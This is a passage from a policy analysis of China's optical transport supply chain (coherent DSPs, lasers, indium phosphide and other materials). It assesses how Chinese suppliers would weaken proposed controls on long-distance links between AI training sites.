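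ZTE's design selects the laser's frequency with two silicon rings and an interferometer. Each ring favors a series of evenly spaced frequencies, but the spacing differs slightly between the rings, so the two series line up strongly at only one frequency. Small shifts in the rings' frequencies move the shared frequency across the whole band. In 2023, 冯 and 陈 thought a laser with this range might need two chips and a switch between them, so the new design suggests progress in three years. Shen doesn't identify the maker of the chip that generates the light, so that chip could still be foreign.

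The same article describes a transceiver that sends 128 billion symbols a second, using thin-film lithium niobate modulators and a silicon receiver. ZTE says it has developed the device but does not claim to sell it in volume. There are no independent measurements of either the laser or the transceiver.

Other sources also suggest that China is strong in the modulator material. 祝, 陈 and colleagues, in a 2025 strategy report for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, judge that companies in Jinan and Shanghai lead the world in thin-film lithium niobate wafers. At the 2024 trade show, AFR, a Chinese component maker, exhibited a coherent modulator for 130 billion symbols a second. Kozlov and Cao also report a Chinese test of a lithium niobate chip with a bandwidth of 110 gigahertz. A foreign ban on modulator exports to China would therefore probably achieve little.

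The academy report also says that the National Information Optoelectronics Innovation Center in Wuhan has put silicon optical chips for 100 to 400 Gb/s transceivers, including coherent ones, into large-scale use. The report's contributors know the industry well but have an interest in its reputation, since they include employees of Accelink, China's best-known maker of optical components, and of the state-owned group behind both Accelink and FiberHome.

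祝 and colleagues report several weaknesses in China's shared production lines for silicon optics. The lines work at 90 to 180 nanometers, compared with 45 nanometers at the American company GlobalFoundries. This gap matters less than it would for a DSP, because the wavelength of light limits how far optical parts can shrink. Delay is a more serious problem. A production run for chips with modulators or detectors can take a year, so a designer who finds a mistake may have to wait another year to test the correction. They also report that quality and consistency vary between the lines.

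Wavelength-selective switches are harder to assess. 冯 and 陈 report that by 2023, versions for the shorter-wavelength half of the new spectrum were in large-scale commercial use, and versions for the longer half were ready for such use. They don't name the manufacturers. Accelink advertises its own switches, so the American monopoly that Cignal AI found in 2018 has probably ended. There are no published figures on how many of the backbone's switches are Chinese.

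### A plan to replace imports

Before the denial order, China had already decided to reduce its dependence on foreign optical parts. An industry roadmap that the government released in early 2018 called for Chinese companies to supply more than 60 percent of low-end and mid-range optical chips by 2022, but only a little over 20 percent of high-end ones. The planners evidently expected foreign companies to keep supplying most high-end chips for years.

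The plan led to a surge of investment. Cignal AI, whose analysts attended the same 2024 trade show, concluded that the investment had massively increased China's manufacturing capacity and research ability. But apart from a few large companies, most Chinese component makers remained small and hard to tell apart, and together they made more than the domestic market could absorb.

Huawei buys as many components as it can from its subsidiary HiSilicon and a small volume from an outside company to maintain a second source, an approach Cignal AI calls "1+1". Other Chinese suppliers had trouble selling to Huawei because their supply chains still contained American parts. As of September 2024, Huawei had apparently gone further than these suppliers in replacing foreign parts, and a Chinese-branded part could still contain foreign components.

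The best evidence that Huawei can manage without American optical parts is that it led the world in optical transport revenue in 2025, about five years after US export restrictions forced it to do without them. Semiconductor Today reports that because of those restrictions, NeoPhotonics, an American maker of lasers and other coherent components, went from an operating profit of $9.9 million in the third quarter of 2020 to a loss of $6.9 million in the fourth. Stockpiled parts could explain how Huawei kept up its sales for the first year or two, but they are a much less likely explanation for the fifth.

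### Who designs the DSPs?

Huawei is among the equipment makers that control their own coherent DSPs, according to Cignal AI's *Tracking the Coherent DSP Supply Chain 2026* (2026). Its HiSilicon unit designs them, and was a leading chip designer well before the US restrictions. CSIS's *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel* notes that in late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometer processors, which both had designed themselves. A distributor's catalog, IC-Online's *Solution HiSilicon*, also lists a 100 Gb/s coherent module from HiSilicon, with indium phosphide chips for the laser, modulator and receiver. A catalog is weak evidence, but the listing is consistent with Huawei making most of a transceiver's parts itself.

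ZTE's record is less clear. ZTE wrote in a 2023 white paper that the new long-distance 400 Gb/s equipment used a 5-nanometer DSP, without naming the supplier. At the time, ZTE had verified its own 100 Gb/s chip, was developing a 400 Gb/s one and had only begun research for 800 Gb/s. The DSP in the 5,616 km trial therefore almost certainly came from another company, quite possibly an American or Japanese one. A year later, ZTE praised China Mobile for "achieving in-house core components" on the backbone, but didn't say which components it meant.

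ZTE now claims, in a 2026 sales brochure for banks, to have developed its full range of optical transport chips. The brochure shows its manufacturing process advancing from 28 nanometers in 2015 to 7 in 2022 and 5 in 2025. The range includes chips that switch and package data, and coherent modules of up to 800 Gb/s. The brochure doesn't specifically list a coherent DSP or name the factory that makes the chips. ZTE may well have its own DSP in production by now, but no independent source confirms it.

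No public account appears to identify the DSP in FiberHome's 400 Gb/s systems. The United States put FiberHome on the Entity List in 2020, so the company may have difficulty buying an American one.

Some Chinese modules use American chips. Marvell (2022) announced that Hisense Broadband, a Chinese transceiver maker, had based a 400 Gb/s coherent pluggable module on Marvell's Deneb DSP, so a control on DSPs would affect that module. The optical chips that HiSilicon and Accelink exhibited in 2024 were mostly lasers and detectors for direct-detection modules, so they are little evidence that China is self-sufficient in coherent equipment.

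### Who manufactures them?

TSMC made HiSilicon's most advanced chips until 2020. That year the United States began requiring a license from any company that used American machinery to build Huawei-designed chips for delivery to Huawei. TechCentral noted that even SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses such machinery. The rule didn't at first cover chips that a foundry shipped to a third party, but the United States extended it to those chips within months, and TSMC stopped deliveries in September 2020.

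TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020) reports that TSMC began making more of Huawei's 7-nanometer base-station chips in late 2019, which gave Huawei enough to supply Chinese operators through at least 2021. Huawei may also have stockpiled coherent DSPs, which would have been easier because it needs far fewer of them. At the 400 chips per wafer assumed earlier, 23 wafers would have covered all 9,000 of the 400 Gb/s ports expected in China by June 2024. Huawei's continued sales therefore don't prove that it has a Chinese source of DSPs.

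Stockpiled chips become a less likely explanation with each new generation of equipment. A stockpiled chip for the 400 Gb/s backbone would have had to be ready for production more than three years before the first link opened. The main alternative explanation is that SMIC makes the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that SMIC makes all of Huawei's high-volume chips, though a large share of those from its 7-nanometer-class process are defective. Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone in December 2025 and found a SMIC-made processor, which it called the most advanced yet manufactured in China. A Huawei-backed factory in Qingdao may become a second source. Nikkei's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* says the factory is testing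 14-nanometer production and aims to reach 7 nanometers.

Nobody appears to have published a similar examination of Huawei's current coherent DSPs, so the claim that SMIC makes them remains an inference. It should be treated with caution because, five years after the cutoff, TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the processor dies in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). Taiwan added both Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025 (TechInsights, *Taiwan’s Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC*, 2025), which should make further supply from TSMC less likely.

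The 2020 rule applies to Huawei but not to ZTE. If ZTE's 5-nanometer chips are real, TSMC or Samsung probably makes them, since SMIC has struggled even with 7-nanometer-class chips. ZTE may therefore have newer chips than Huawei but be more exposed to a new restriction. If a new rule denied it access to foreign foundries, ZTE would probably have to redesign its DSPs for SMIC, buy older foreign ones or ask for help from HiSilicon, which is owned by its competitor Huawei.

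### What an older process costs

A newer chipmaking process fits more transistors into the same area, and each uses less power. A 7-nanometer DSP can correct dispersion and errors with the same calculations as a 5-nanometer one, but the chip is bigger and gives off more heat.

冯 and 陈 list how much power and area each new process saves. When multiplied together, their figures give the approximate cost of moving the same design backward:

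| Process | Power compared with 5 nm | Chip area compared with 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 1 | 1 |
| 7 nm | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 16 nm | 3.6 times | 6 times |
| 28 nm | 9 times | 12 times |

Suppose a 400 Gb/s long-distance transceiver uses 12 watts for a 5-nanometer DSP and 8 watts for everything else. The total of 20 watts would fit within the 24-watt limit of the pluggable format that ZTE uses. A 7-nanometer DSP would raise the total to about 25 watts, just over the limit, so the designer would have to trim some functions or improve the cooling. A 16-nanometer DSP would raise it to about 51 watts, which is too much for a pluggable but well within the 90 watts allowed for a large embedded module.

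For the 16 Tb/s link, 80 transceivers with 16-nanometer DSPs would use about 2.5 kilowatts more than 80 with 5-nanometer ones, while a single rack of 72 NVIDIA chips uses around 120 kilowatts. The extra power would also be relatively small in Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site network. Each 6-petabit link would need 30,000 transceivers of 400 Gb/s, and using 7-nanometer DSPs would add about 150 kilowatts per link, while the whole network would draw gigawatts. Telecom operators would care more, since they pay to power and cool ports in thousands of small buildings.

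Low yields are also less of a problem for DSPs than for AI chips. If a DSP of 150 square millimeters grew by a factor of 1.8, a wafer would hold about 220 of them. Even if only 30 percent worked, two wafers would be enough for 80 transceivers, and about 140 wafers would be enough for the 9,000 ports. A large chip factory can start that many wafers in a day. Huawei's AI processors compete for the same production lines, but the DSPs would use very little of their capacity.

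Speed is a harder limit than heat. At 130 billion symbols a second, the converters in the DSP must take about 170 billion samples a second, which is more difficult with slower transistors. A designer can get around this by lowering the symbol rate and using more channels. In the white paper's simulations, 80 channels of 200 Gb/s, each at 64 billion symbols a second, reached 2,550 km on ordinary fiber. Together they carry 16 Tb/s on one fiber pair, but they need 160 transceivers instead of 80.

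Earlier commercial products also show that older chip processes are good enough. Marvell's *Deneb Coherent DSP*, a product page, describes a 7-nanometer chip for 400 Gb/s links, including long-distance links and those between datacenters. Cignal AI's *Clariphy First 16nm Coherent Optical Networking Platform* (2016) reports that ClariPhy, an American chip designer, announced a 16-nanometer platform that year as the basis for 400 Gb/s coherent DSPs and was already demonstrating a 200 Gb/s chip. China needs only to match products like these to link two AI sites.

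A lack of newer chip processes would hurt most in the next generations of equipment. Yet *Evolution and Challenges of Algorithms and Chip in Longhaul Optical Transmission Systems* (Li, Zhou and Xin, 2025) argues that raising symbol rates further is becoming impractical for everyone. It estimates that future long-distance channels of 1.6 and 3.2 Tb/s would need more than 500 billion symbols a second if they kept to QPSK. It proposes spreading each signal over several wavelengths and running several fibers of the same cable in parallel, with shared lasers and amplifiers. This still requires efficient DSPs and amplifiers that nobody has built yet, but it would make progress depend less on the speed of a single channel.

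### Design software and test instruments

A chip designer needs software to lay out billions of transistors and check the result before production. Three companies dominate the market for this software. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens is German but bases its chip design business in the United States. HiSilicon could keep using the versions it already had in 2020, but these become less useful with each new manufacturing process. The United States stopped sales of this software to China in May 2025, then allowed them again in July as part of a trade deal. The break was too short to show how well Chinese designers would cope with a permanent one.

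Design software for optical chips is another weak point. 祝 and colleagues list missing core design software among China's main problems. In optical computing, a related field, they report that Chinese programs can simulate some standard components but not those with new structures or materials, and that engineers still have to design the optical and electronic chips separately. This makes mistakes more likely, which can cause long delays because a test run can take a year.

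Developers of coherent equipment also need oscilloscopes fast enough to capture the signal. A signal of 130 billion symbols a second requires a bandwidth of at least 65 gigahertz. American companies, especially Keysight, have long led this market. In October 2025 Wanliyan, a Chinese company, announced a 90-gigahertz oscilloscope, which would be fast enough if it works as advertised. Losing access to foreign instruments would mostly delay new designs, because factories can keep testing existing products with the instruments they already own.

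### Chinese tests of training across sites

Chinese operators have also tested training a model across several datacenters, which is the use a control would try to prevent. China Telecom connected 64 AI chips in three datacenters, with 16 chips in each of two sites and 32 in the third. The links were 60 and 80 km long and had a bandwidth of 6.4 Tb/s. Kozlov and Cao report that a model with 10 billion parameters trained at more than 95 percent of the speed of a single cluster when the sites were within 100 km of each other.

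The links had ample capacity for such a small model. With 2 bytes per value, one exchange of gradients takes 160 gigabits, which 6.4 Tb/s can carry in 25 milliseconds. A trillion-parameter model would need 2.5 seconds per exchange on the same links, so China Telecom might need to add capacity to train a frontier model this way. Still, Chinese engineers had the whole arrangement working by 2024. The published account doesn't name the makers of the optical equipment.

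China Mobile has analyzed which ways of dividing a model's work among chips tolerate distance. It recommends keeping the method that splits individual calculations inside one server, because it requires the most communication. It also recommends keeping models built from many specialized parts, called experts, at one site, because their chips must wait for frequent data exchanges. Placing a model's layers at different sites should work over 100 km in theory, but China Mobile had not yet verified this. It considers data-parallel training feasible over 100 km but unproven over 1,000 km.

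So far, Chinese operators have published evidence of synchronized training only over short distances, where they could use several kinds of equipment. Their new backbone already has enough reach and capacity for them to try it over 1,000 km.

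## How would Chinese suppliers limit a control run by other countries?

Huawei, ZTE and FiberHome can already build a 1,000 km link with enough capacity to train a trillion-parameter model. How much this weakens a control depends on where the AI sites are and whether China takes part. The table compares four cases, with timings estimated from market evidence and from how long buyers have needed to change suppliers.

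| Case | Who must cooperate | Who could supply instead | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and its allies deny equipment to AI sites in China | US, Japan, Finland or the EU; Taiwan and South Korea for chips | Huawei, ZTE, FiberHome | At once for one link; a year or more for a very large network |
| They set conditions on sales to third countries | The same governments, plus the host country | Mainly Huawei, then ZTE | Perhaps weeks for one link; about a year for an operator's network |
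| They limit links at home | Domestic vendors and site owners | Sellers of used equipment; Chinese makers of direct-detection modules | At once |
| The US and China both agree to limits | Both governments, their vendors, and allied suppliers | Hidden production and existing stock | At once from stock |

### AI sites in China

The United States and its allies could probably stop most direct sales of their coherent equipment to China. A developer there would then buy from Huawei or lease channels from a Chinese operator, and either could easily provide the 16 Tb/s link in the earlier example.

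Chinese suppliers would take longer to equip a very large network. Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run would need about 690,000 transceivers of 400 Gb/s. At the chip size and yield assumed earlier for a Chinese 7-nanometer process, their DSPs would use roughly 10,000 wafers from production lines that Huawei also needs for AI processors. But the same run would need some $150 billion of AI chips, which US export controls already make hard for China to get. Denying optics would add most to those controls if China had plenty of AI chips and few transceivers, which is close to the opposite of its present position.

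Chinese telecom operators might suffer more than AI developers. ZTE probably depends on foreign foundries for its newest chips, so a strict control could leave operators relying more on Huawei, which they would dislike. When the United States cut off ZTE in 2018, Cignal AI expected FiberHome to gain the most business in China because operators were wary of giving Huawei too much power.

### AI sites in third countries

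Replacement sales matter more in countries that buy from both sides. Huawei earned 41 percent of telecom equipment revenue outside North America in 2025, according to a Dell'Oro Group analysis reported in TelecomLead's *Huawei Achieves 41% Global Telecom Equipment Market Share Through Technology Leadership*. That figure overstates Huawei's position in a typical third country because it includes China, and it covers mobile and broadband equipment as well as optics. When Dell'Oro excludes China instead of North America, the leading vendors' shares are more balanced.

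Huawei has expanded in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and parts of Europe, so a buyer who objects to an American condition will often have a Huawei sales team nearby. ZTE was a much smaller alternative abroad in 2018, when Cignal AI put its share of the optical market in Europe, the Middle East and Africa at about 5 percent.

In the same analysis, Cignal AI expected Nokia and Huawei to take about 12 months to start earning revenue from ZTE's former customers outside China, which gives a rough idea of how long a switch takes. An operator has to test new equipment and connect it to the software that runs its existing network. A private link between two new AI sites has no older network to fit into, so its owner could probably switch much faster if Huawei had the equipment in stock.

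A condition on the sale of optics is therefore weak by itself. It would be stronger as part of a license for AI chips, because Huawei has more trouble replacing chips than optics. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips through overseas datacenters. A similar rule could require any foreign site with American chips to declare all its outside links, whoever made the transceivers. The owner could still buy Huawei's optics but would have to report them or risk losing its supply of chips.

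This would leave out sites that use Chinese AI chips. Huawei makes both AI chips and optical equipment, so it could sell them together without American conditions, at least until it ran short of processors. American officials would also need the host government's permission to inspect a site. A government that wants more American chips has a reason to grant it.

Buyers would also consider what the condition requires of them. Declaring two addresses is a small burden, but a reporting function inside an American DSP might make a foreign operator uneasy enough to choose Huawei, even if Huawei's equipment cost more. Large operators often keep two suppliers, so Western vendors would probably retain some business in these countries, but a developer that wanted to hide a link would buy the Chinese supplier's equipment for it.

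### Links at home

Chinese vendors are least able to undermine a limit inside the United States. Existing restrictions keep Huawei and ZTE out of most American networks, and Ciena has nearly half the US optical market, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. An American developer who wanted to avoid a license for coherent equipment would probably look for used modules before trying to import Huawei's.

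Short links are different because they can use direct detection, and Chinese companies lead that market. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink together supply most of the high-speed transceivers inside American datacenters, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). In 2024, Innolight earned 87 percent of its revenue outside China and Eoptolink earned 78 percent. A typical AI datacenter contains millions of transceivers, according to the foundation. A developer who wanted to link two nearby sites at 16 Tb/s could take the 80 modules it needed from ordinary supplies without Innolight or an inspector counting boxes noticing. A limit on short links therefore has to apply to the owner of the sites.

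Huawei still supplies networks in parts of Europe, so governments there would need to include it in any licensing system. They could require Huawei to register and keep records as a condition of selling in their countries, as they would for Ciena or Nokia, and Huawei would have a commercial reason to comply. Officials might accept Huawei's shipping records more readily than signed reports from a Huawei DSP, which would be hard to verify.

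China would have little reason to retaliate against a domestic limit that treated Chinese companies the same as others. Shutting those companies out is riskier. American cloud companies warned the White House that if it banned Chinese transceivers, China might withhold indium phosphide.

### The indium phosphide licenses

According to Quinn, China controls the basic materials in the supply chain. Indium phosphide is the most important of them for coherent equipment. Laser makers grow the layers of a laser on a substrate, a thin disc of indium phosphide crystal. China produced 70 percent of the world's indium in 2024.

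On February 4, 2025, China announced that exporting indium phosphide, two other indium compounds and the know-how to produce them would require a license, effective immediately. The rule applies to every destination and has no exemption for civilian buyers. Shanghai Metals Market's *Ministry of Commerce and General Administration of Customs* (2025) gives the text.

China's export rule on indium phosphide hit an American company, AXT, hardest. AXT has its headquarters in California but makes most of its indium phosphide substrates in China, and it received its first export permits in late June 2025, nearly five months after the rule began. AXT and Sumitomo Electric of Japan make almost 80 percent of the world's indium phosphide substrates, and JX Advanced Metals, also Japanese, makes about 10 percent, according to Mining Weekly's *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI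 data centre rollout*.

The revenue figures below come from Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* (2026) and its reports on the neighboring quarters.

| Quarter | AXT's total revenue | Revenue from indium phosphide |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $18.0 million | $3.6 million |
| Q3 2025 | $28.0 million | $13.1 million |
| Q4 2025 | $23.0 million | Not available |
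| Q1 2026 | $26.9 million | $13.6 million |
| Q2 2026 | $47.6 million | $30.7 million |
| Q3 2026 | $73.4 million | $54.3 million |

Export permits arrived unevenly. In January 2026 AXT cut its revenue forecast for the previous quarter because China's Commerce Ministry had issued fewer permits than expected. The company had customers for the material but couldn't ship it in December. In the first quarter of 2026, North America provided 1 percent of AXT's revenue, down from 6 percent a year earlier. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026) links this drop to the permit restrictions.

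The controls also disrupted substrate supplies to AXT's customers VPEC and LandMark, two Taiwanese makers of optical components. The average price of a 6-inch indium phosphide wafer rose 250 percent to $5,000 after the controls began, although fast-growing demand from AI datacenters must account for part of the increase. Mining Weekly also reports that at least two large American photonics companies asked industry groups to help them get licenses.

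Coherent, which buys mainly from AXT, warned investors of a shortage in early May 2026. About a week later its chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined the business delegation on President Trump's trip to China, partly to raise the license delays. American and Chinese trade negotiators had discussed the delays in Seoul before the summit. In late May, China began approving a new batch of exports, but people in the industry said the relief was limited, according to *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026). No public evidence shows that Anderson's appeal led to the approvals.

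Nvidia announced investments of $2 billion each in Coherent and Lumentum in March. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* describes them as a way to secure supply. The money can pay for more laser production but not for an export permit, and a new substrate plant usually takes two to three years to start production. Coherent planned to double its indium phosphide wafer capacity in Texas in 2026 and more than double it again by the end of 2027. If that means processing more wafers into lasers, Coherent will need more substrates from suppliers such as AXT.

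By November, AXT's order backlog had grown in three months from over $100 million to more than $500 million, and higher prices had helped raise its gross margin to 56 percent, from 22 percent a year earlier. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3* reports that the company was still rationing supplies to all its customers because it couldn't add capacity fast enough. Sales to Chinese laser makers, which need no export license, had also grown strongly, so AXT's record sales don't prove that licenses had become easy to get.

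### How much would a cutoff hurt coherent optics?

A complete halt to Chinese exports would hurt datacenter construction far more than links between sites. If each coherent transceiver contained 10 square millimeters of indium phosphide, a size assumed for illustration, a 6-inch wafer would supply about 1,750 transceivers before defects, at around $3 of material each. Cignal AI forecast 200,000 ports of the 800ZR class for 2026, which would take about 115 wafers, or fewer than 600 if four-fifths of the devices failed.

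At $5,000 each, 600 wafers cost $3 million, so vendors or a government could stockpile a year's material for those transceivers for less than the price of one rack of AI chips. Without a stockpile, coherent equipment makers would have to compete for wafers in a shortage with makers of lasers for use inside datacenters, a much larger market. The coherent equipment makers would probably get their wafers, because their customers can pay more per laser.

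The threat would still deter governments, because they could not confine the damage to coherent equipment. A country that denied China some transceivers might stall its own datacenter projects. China would be hurt too, because its module makers sell heavily to American cloud companies and would lose orders if those companies stopped building.

### Germanium and erbium

China also controls two materials used in long optical links. Fiber makers add germanium to the core of a fiber so that the glass there bends light inward and keeps it from escaping. Amplifier makers add erbium to short lengths of special fiber, where it absorbs energy from a pump laser and passes it to the signal. As of early December 2026, the controls stood as follows:

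| Material | Chinese export control |
|---|---|
| Indium phosphide | License required since February 2025, for all destinations |
| Germanium | License required; ban on exports to the US suspended until January 27, 2027; ban on US military users in force |
| Erbium | License requirement suspended until January 10, 2027, and never in effect |

China began requiring licenses for germanium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024, soon after the United States expanded its restrictions on chip technology. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages and that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries. China suspended the ban in November 2025 after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce.

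On November 24, 2026, China extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports by two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US research organization, told Voice of America that this was "not an elimination of China's export-control regime" (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Exporters still need licenses, and in 2025 AXT had difficulty getting permits for germanium substrates. Those substrates go into products such as solar cells for satellites, so AXT's difficulty is only indirect evidence of what fiber makers face.

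A germanium cutoff would raise the cost of new cables, but it can't affect fiber already in the ground. Many AI links will use that existing fiber, at least at first.

The package of controls that China announced on October 9, 2025 covered erbium metal, erbium oxide and optical fiber materials that contain erbium, according to the translation in AußenwirtschaftsCenter Peking's *MOFCOM Bekanntmachung 57/2025* (2025). China suspended the erbium rule on November 7, one day before it was due to take effect, according to Pillsbury. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause on the October package now runs to January 10.

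Withholding erbium would do little to limit long links, even if the control took effect. An amplifier typically uses some tens of meters of fiber, with a trace of erbium in a core a few thousandths of a millimeter wide. Together, the 48 amplifiers on the 1,000 km route described earlier would contain less than a milligram of erbium. Manufacturers waste some material making the fiber, but a small stockpile would last them for years.

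### Does denial speed up Chinese substitution?

Cignal AI argued in 2018 that the ZTE ban "will not further accelerate" China's efforts to make its own optical components. Huawei and others were doing advanced optical research before the first ZTE ban in 2016, so the bans only confirmed that they had been right to start. Cignal AI disagreed with people who saw the 2016 ban as the catalyst for the Chinese program.

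The argument is convincing for Huawei's research but less so for the rest of the industry. China released its roadmap for optical components in early 2018, before the order that shut down ZTE but two years after the first ban, so either side can cite it. ZTE was still buying coherent DSPs from Acacia in 2018 and now claims to make its own. It might have developed one anyway to save money or keep up with Huawei, but losing its American suppliers once gave it a much stronger reason to finish one.

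Cutting off foreign supply probably changes what companies buy more than what they research. A new supplier of lasers or switches needs large orders to improve its yields and lower its costs. As long as the foreign product is better and available, customers have little reason to place those orders. A ban removes the foreign product and gives the domestic supplier time to catch up. Huawei is the clearest example, because after 2020 it had to replace American parts or stop selling equipment that used them. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions.

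The indium phosphide controls show the reverse case, in which China restricted the product and Western companies had to respond. Some reduced their dependence on China, as LandMark did by signing a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April 2026, while others increased it. Lumentum had bought mainly from the two Japanese companies, but in July it agreed to reserve capacity at AXT through 2031, with deposits of $87 million, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Lumentum Commits $87 Million to Secure AXT’s InP Wafer Capacity Through 2031*. Coherent also signed a three-year supply agreement with AXT, according to International Business Times' *AXT Stock Rockets 15% as AI Chip Rally Returns* (2026).

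Lumentum and Coherent could accept that risk because China was still approving some exports and no other supplier had enough capacity. A total ban would have forced them to build or find substitutes, however long it took.

### One denial or a lasting condition

The US ban on ZTE worked differently from the indium phosphide licenses. The United States lifted the ban in under three months but kept a condition that it would impose a new one if ZTE broke the rules within ten years.

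China's license requirement has been in force for 22 months. Officials decide on each shipment and can slow exports without announcing a new policy, while the exporter keeps earning money and buyers keep placing orders. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Mining Weekly, describes this approach as part of a "more granular 'materials chokepoint' toolkit" than a ban on finished products.

A condition on coherent equipment would have less force than China's control on indium phosphide, because a buyer in a third country can go to Huawei, while laser makers had nowhere else to get enough indium phosphide. To keep buyers from switching, the condition would have to be less of a burden than switching. A declaration of both endpoints, with a short, fixed deadline for approval, might be light enough. A process like China's probably wouldn't be, since AXT could not predict from one quarter to the next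 how much it would be allowed to ship.

Most buyers have nothing to hide and would accept a light reporting condition if the equipment was good and arrived on time. Their reports would account for most legitimate links, leaving regulators fewer unexplained ones to investigate. A developer set on evading a compute cap would buy elsewhere whether suppliers required reports or were barred from selling to it. Denying sales therefore makes more sense as a penalty for buyers who break the condition than as a starting point, particularly because a buyer who is denied once learns to hold stocks and find another supplier.

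### If the United States and China both agreed

The most serious weakness in the other arrangements is that a developer in a third country could reject one side's terms and buy from the other. An agreement between the United States and China would remove this weakness if Japan and Finland also took part, because nearly all the main designers of coherent DSPs are in those four countries. China could require export licenses for Huawei's coherent equipment, as it does for indium phosphide, and order its state-owned operators to report links between AI sites.

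No published agreement includes joint US-Chinese control of coherent optical equipment, but Scher and colleagues propose a model for computing chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks new AI chips from the factory, and both would sit on its Executive Council. Each government would also run its own checks, since neither would trust the other's claims.

Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Coherent transceivers are harder to track because the 16 Tb/s link needs only 40. A factory that made 200,000 transceivers a year and reported 1 percent of them as scrap would record 2,000 scrapped units. It could divert 40 working units and record them as defective, and an audit of its books would probably miss it.

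Checking the chips wouldn't solve this problem. At the yields assumed earlier for a Chinese 7-nanometer process, two wafers would provide enough DSPs for 80 transceivers of 400 Gb/s. Inspectors would have to find those two wafers in a plant that makes many thousands a month. China would be reluctant to let them in, because the plant also makes chips whose yields and designs it keeps secret. The United States would be just as reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into plants that make American DSPs. Counting indium phosphide wafers would be even less useful, because the same wafers can become lasers for ordinary datacenters.

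Production checks could detect a network as large as Epoch AI's 23-site one. Each of its links needs about 15,000 transceivers of 800 Gb/s, or 7.5 percent of the audited factory's yearly output, and it would be difficult to falsely report that many as scrap. For smaller links, both sides would need to inspect the AI sites. They would already know from the agreement where the AI chips were, so they could trace the fibers leaving those buildings and compare the modules with the declared serial numbers. They would also need a right to search undeclared sites, since a secret site could use transceivers that either country's operators had bought before the agreement began.

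Politics may be a bigger obstacle than inspections. The United States and China are extending their trade truce two months at a time, and China has tied its germanium and erbium suspensions to it. When China announced the latest germanium extension, it was also threatening countermeasures over the new American rules on AI chips. If the limits on links became part of the same bargaining, a tariff dispute could end them, and developers would have a reason to keep spare transceivers ready in case that happened.
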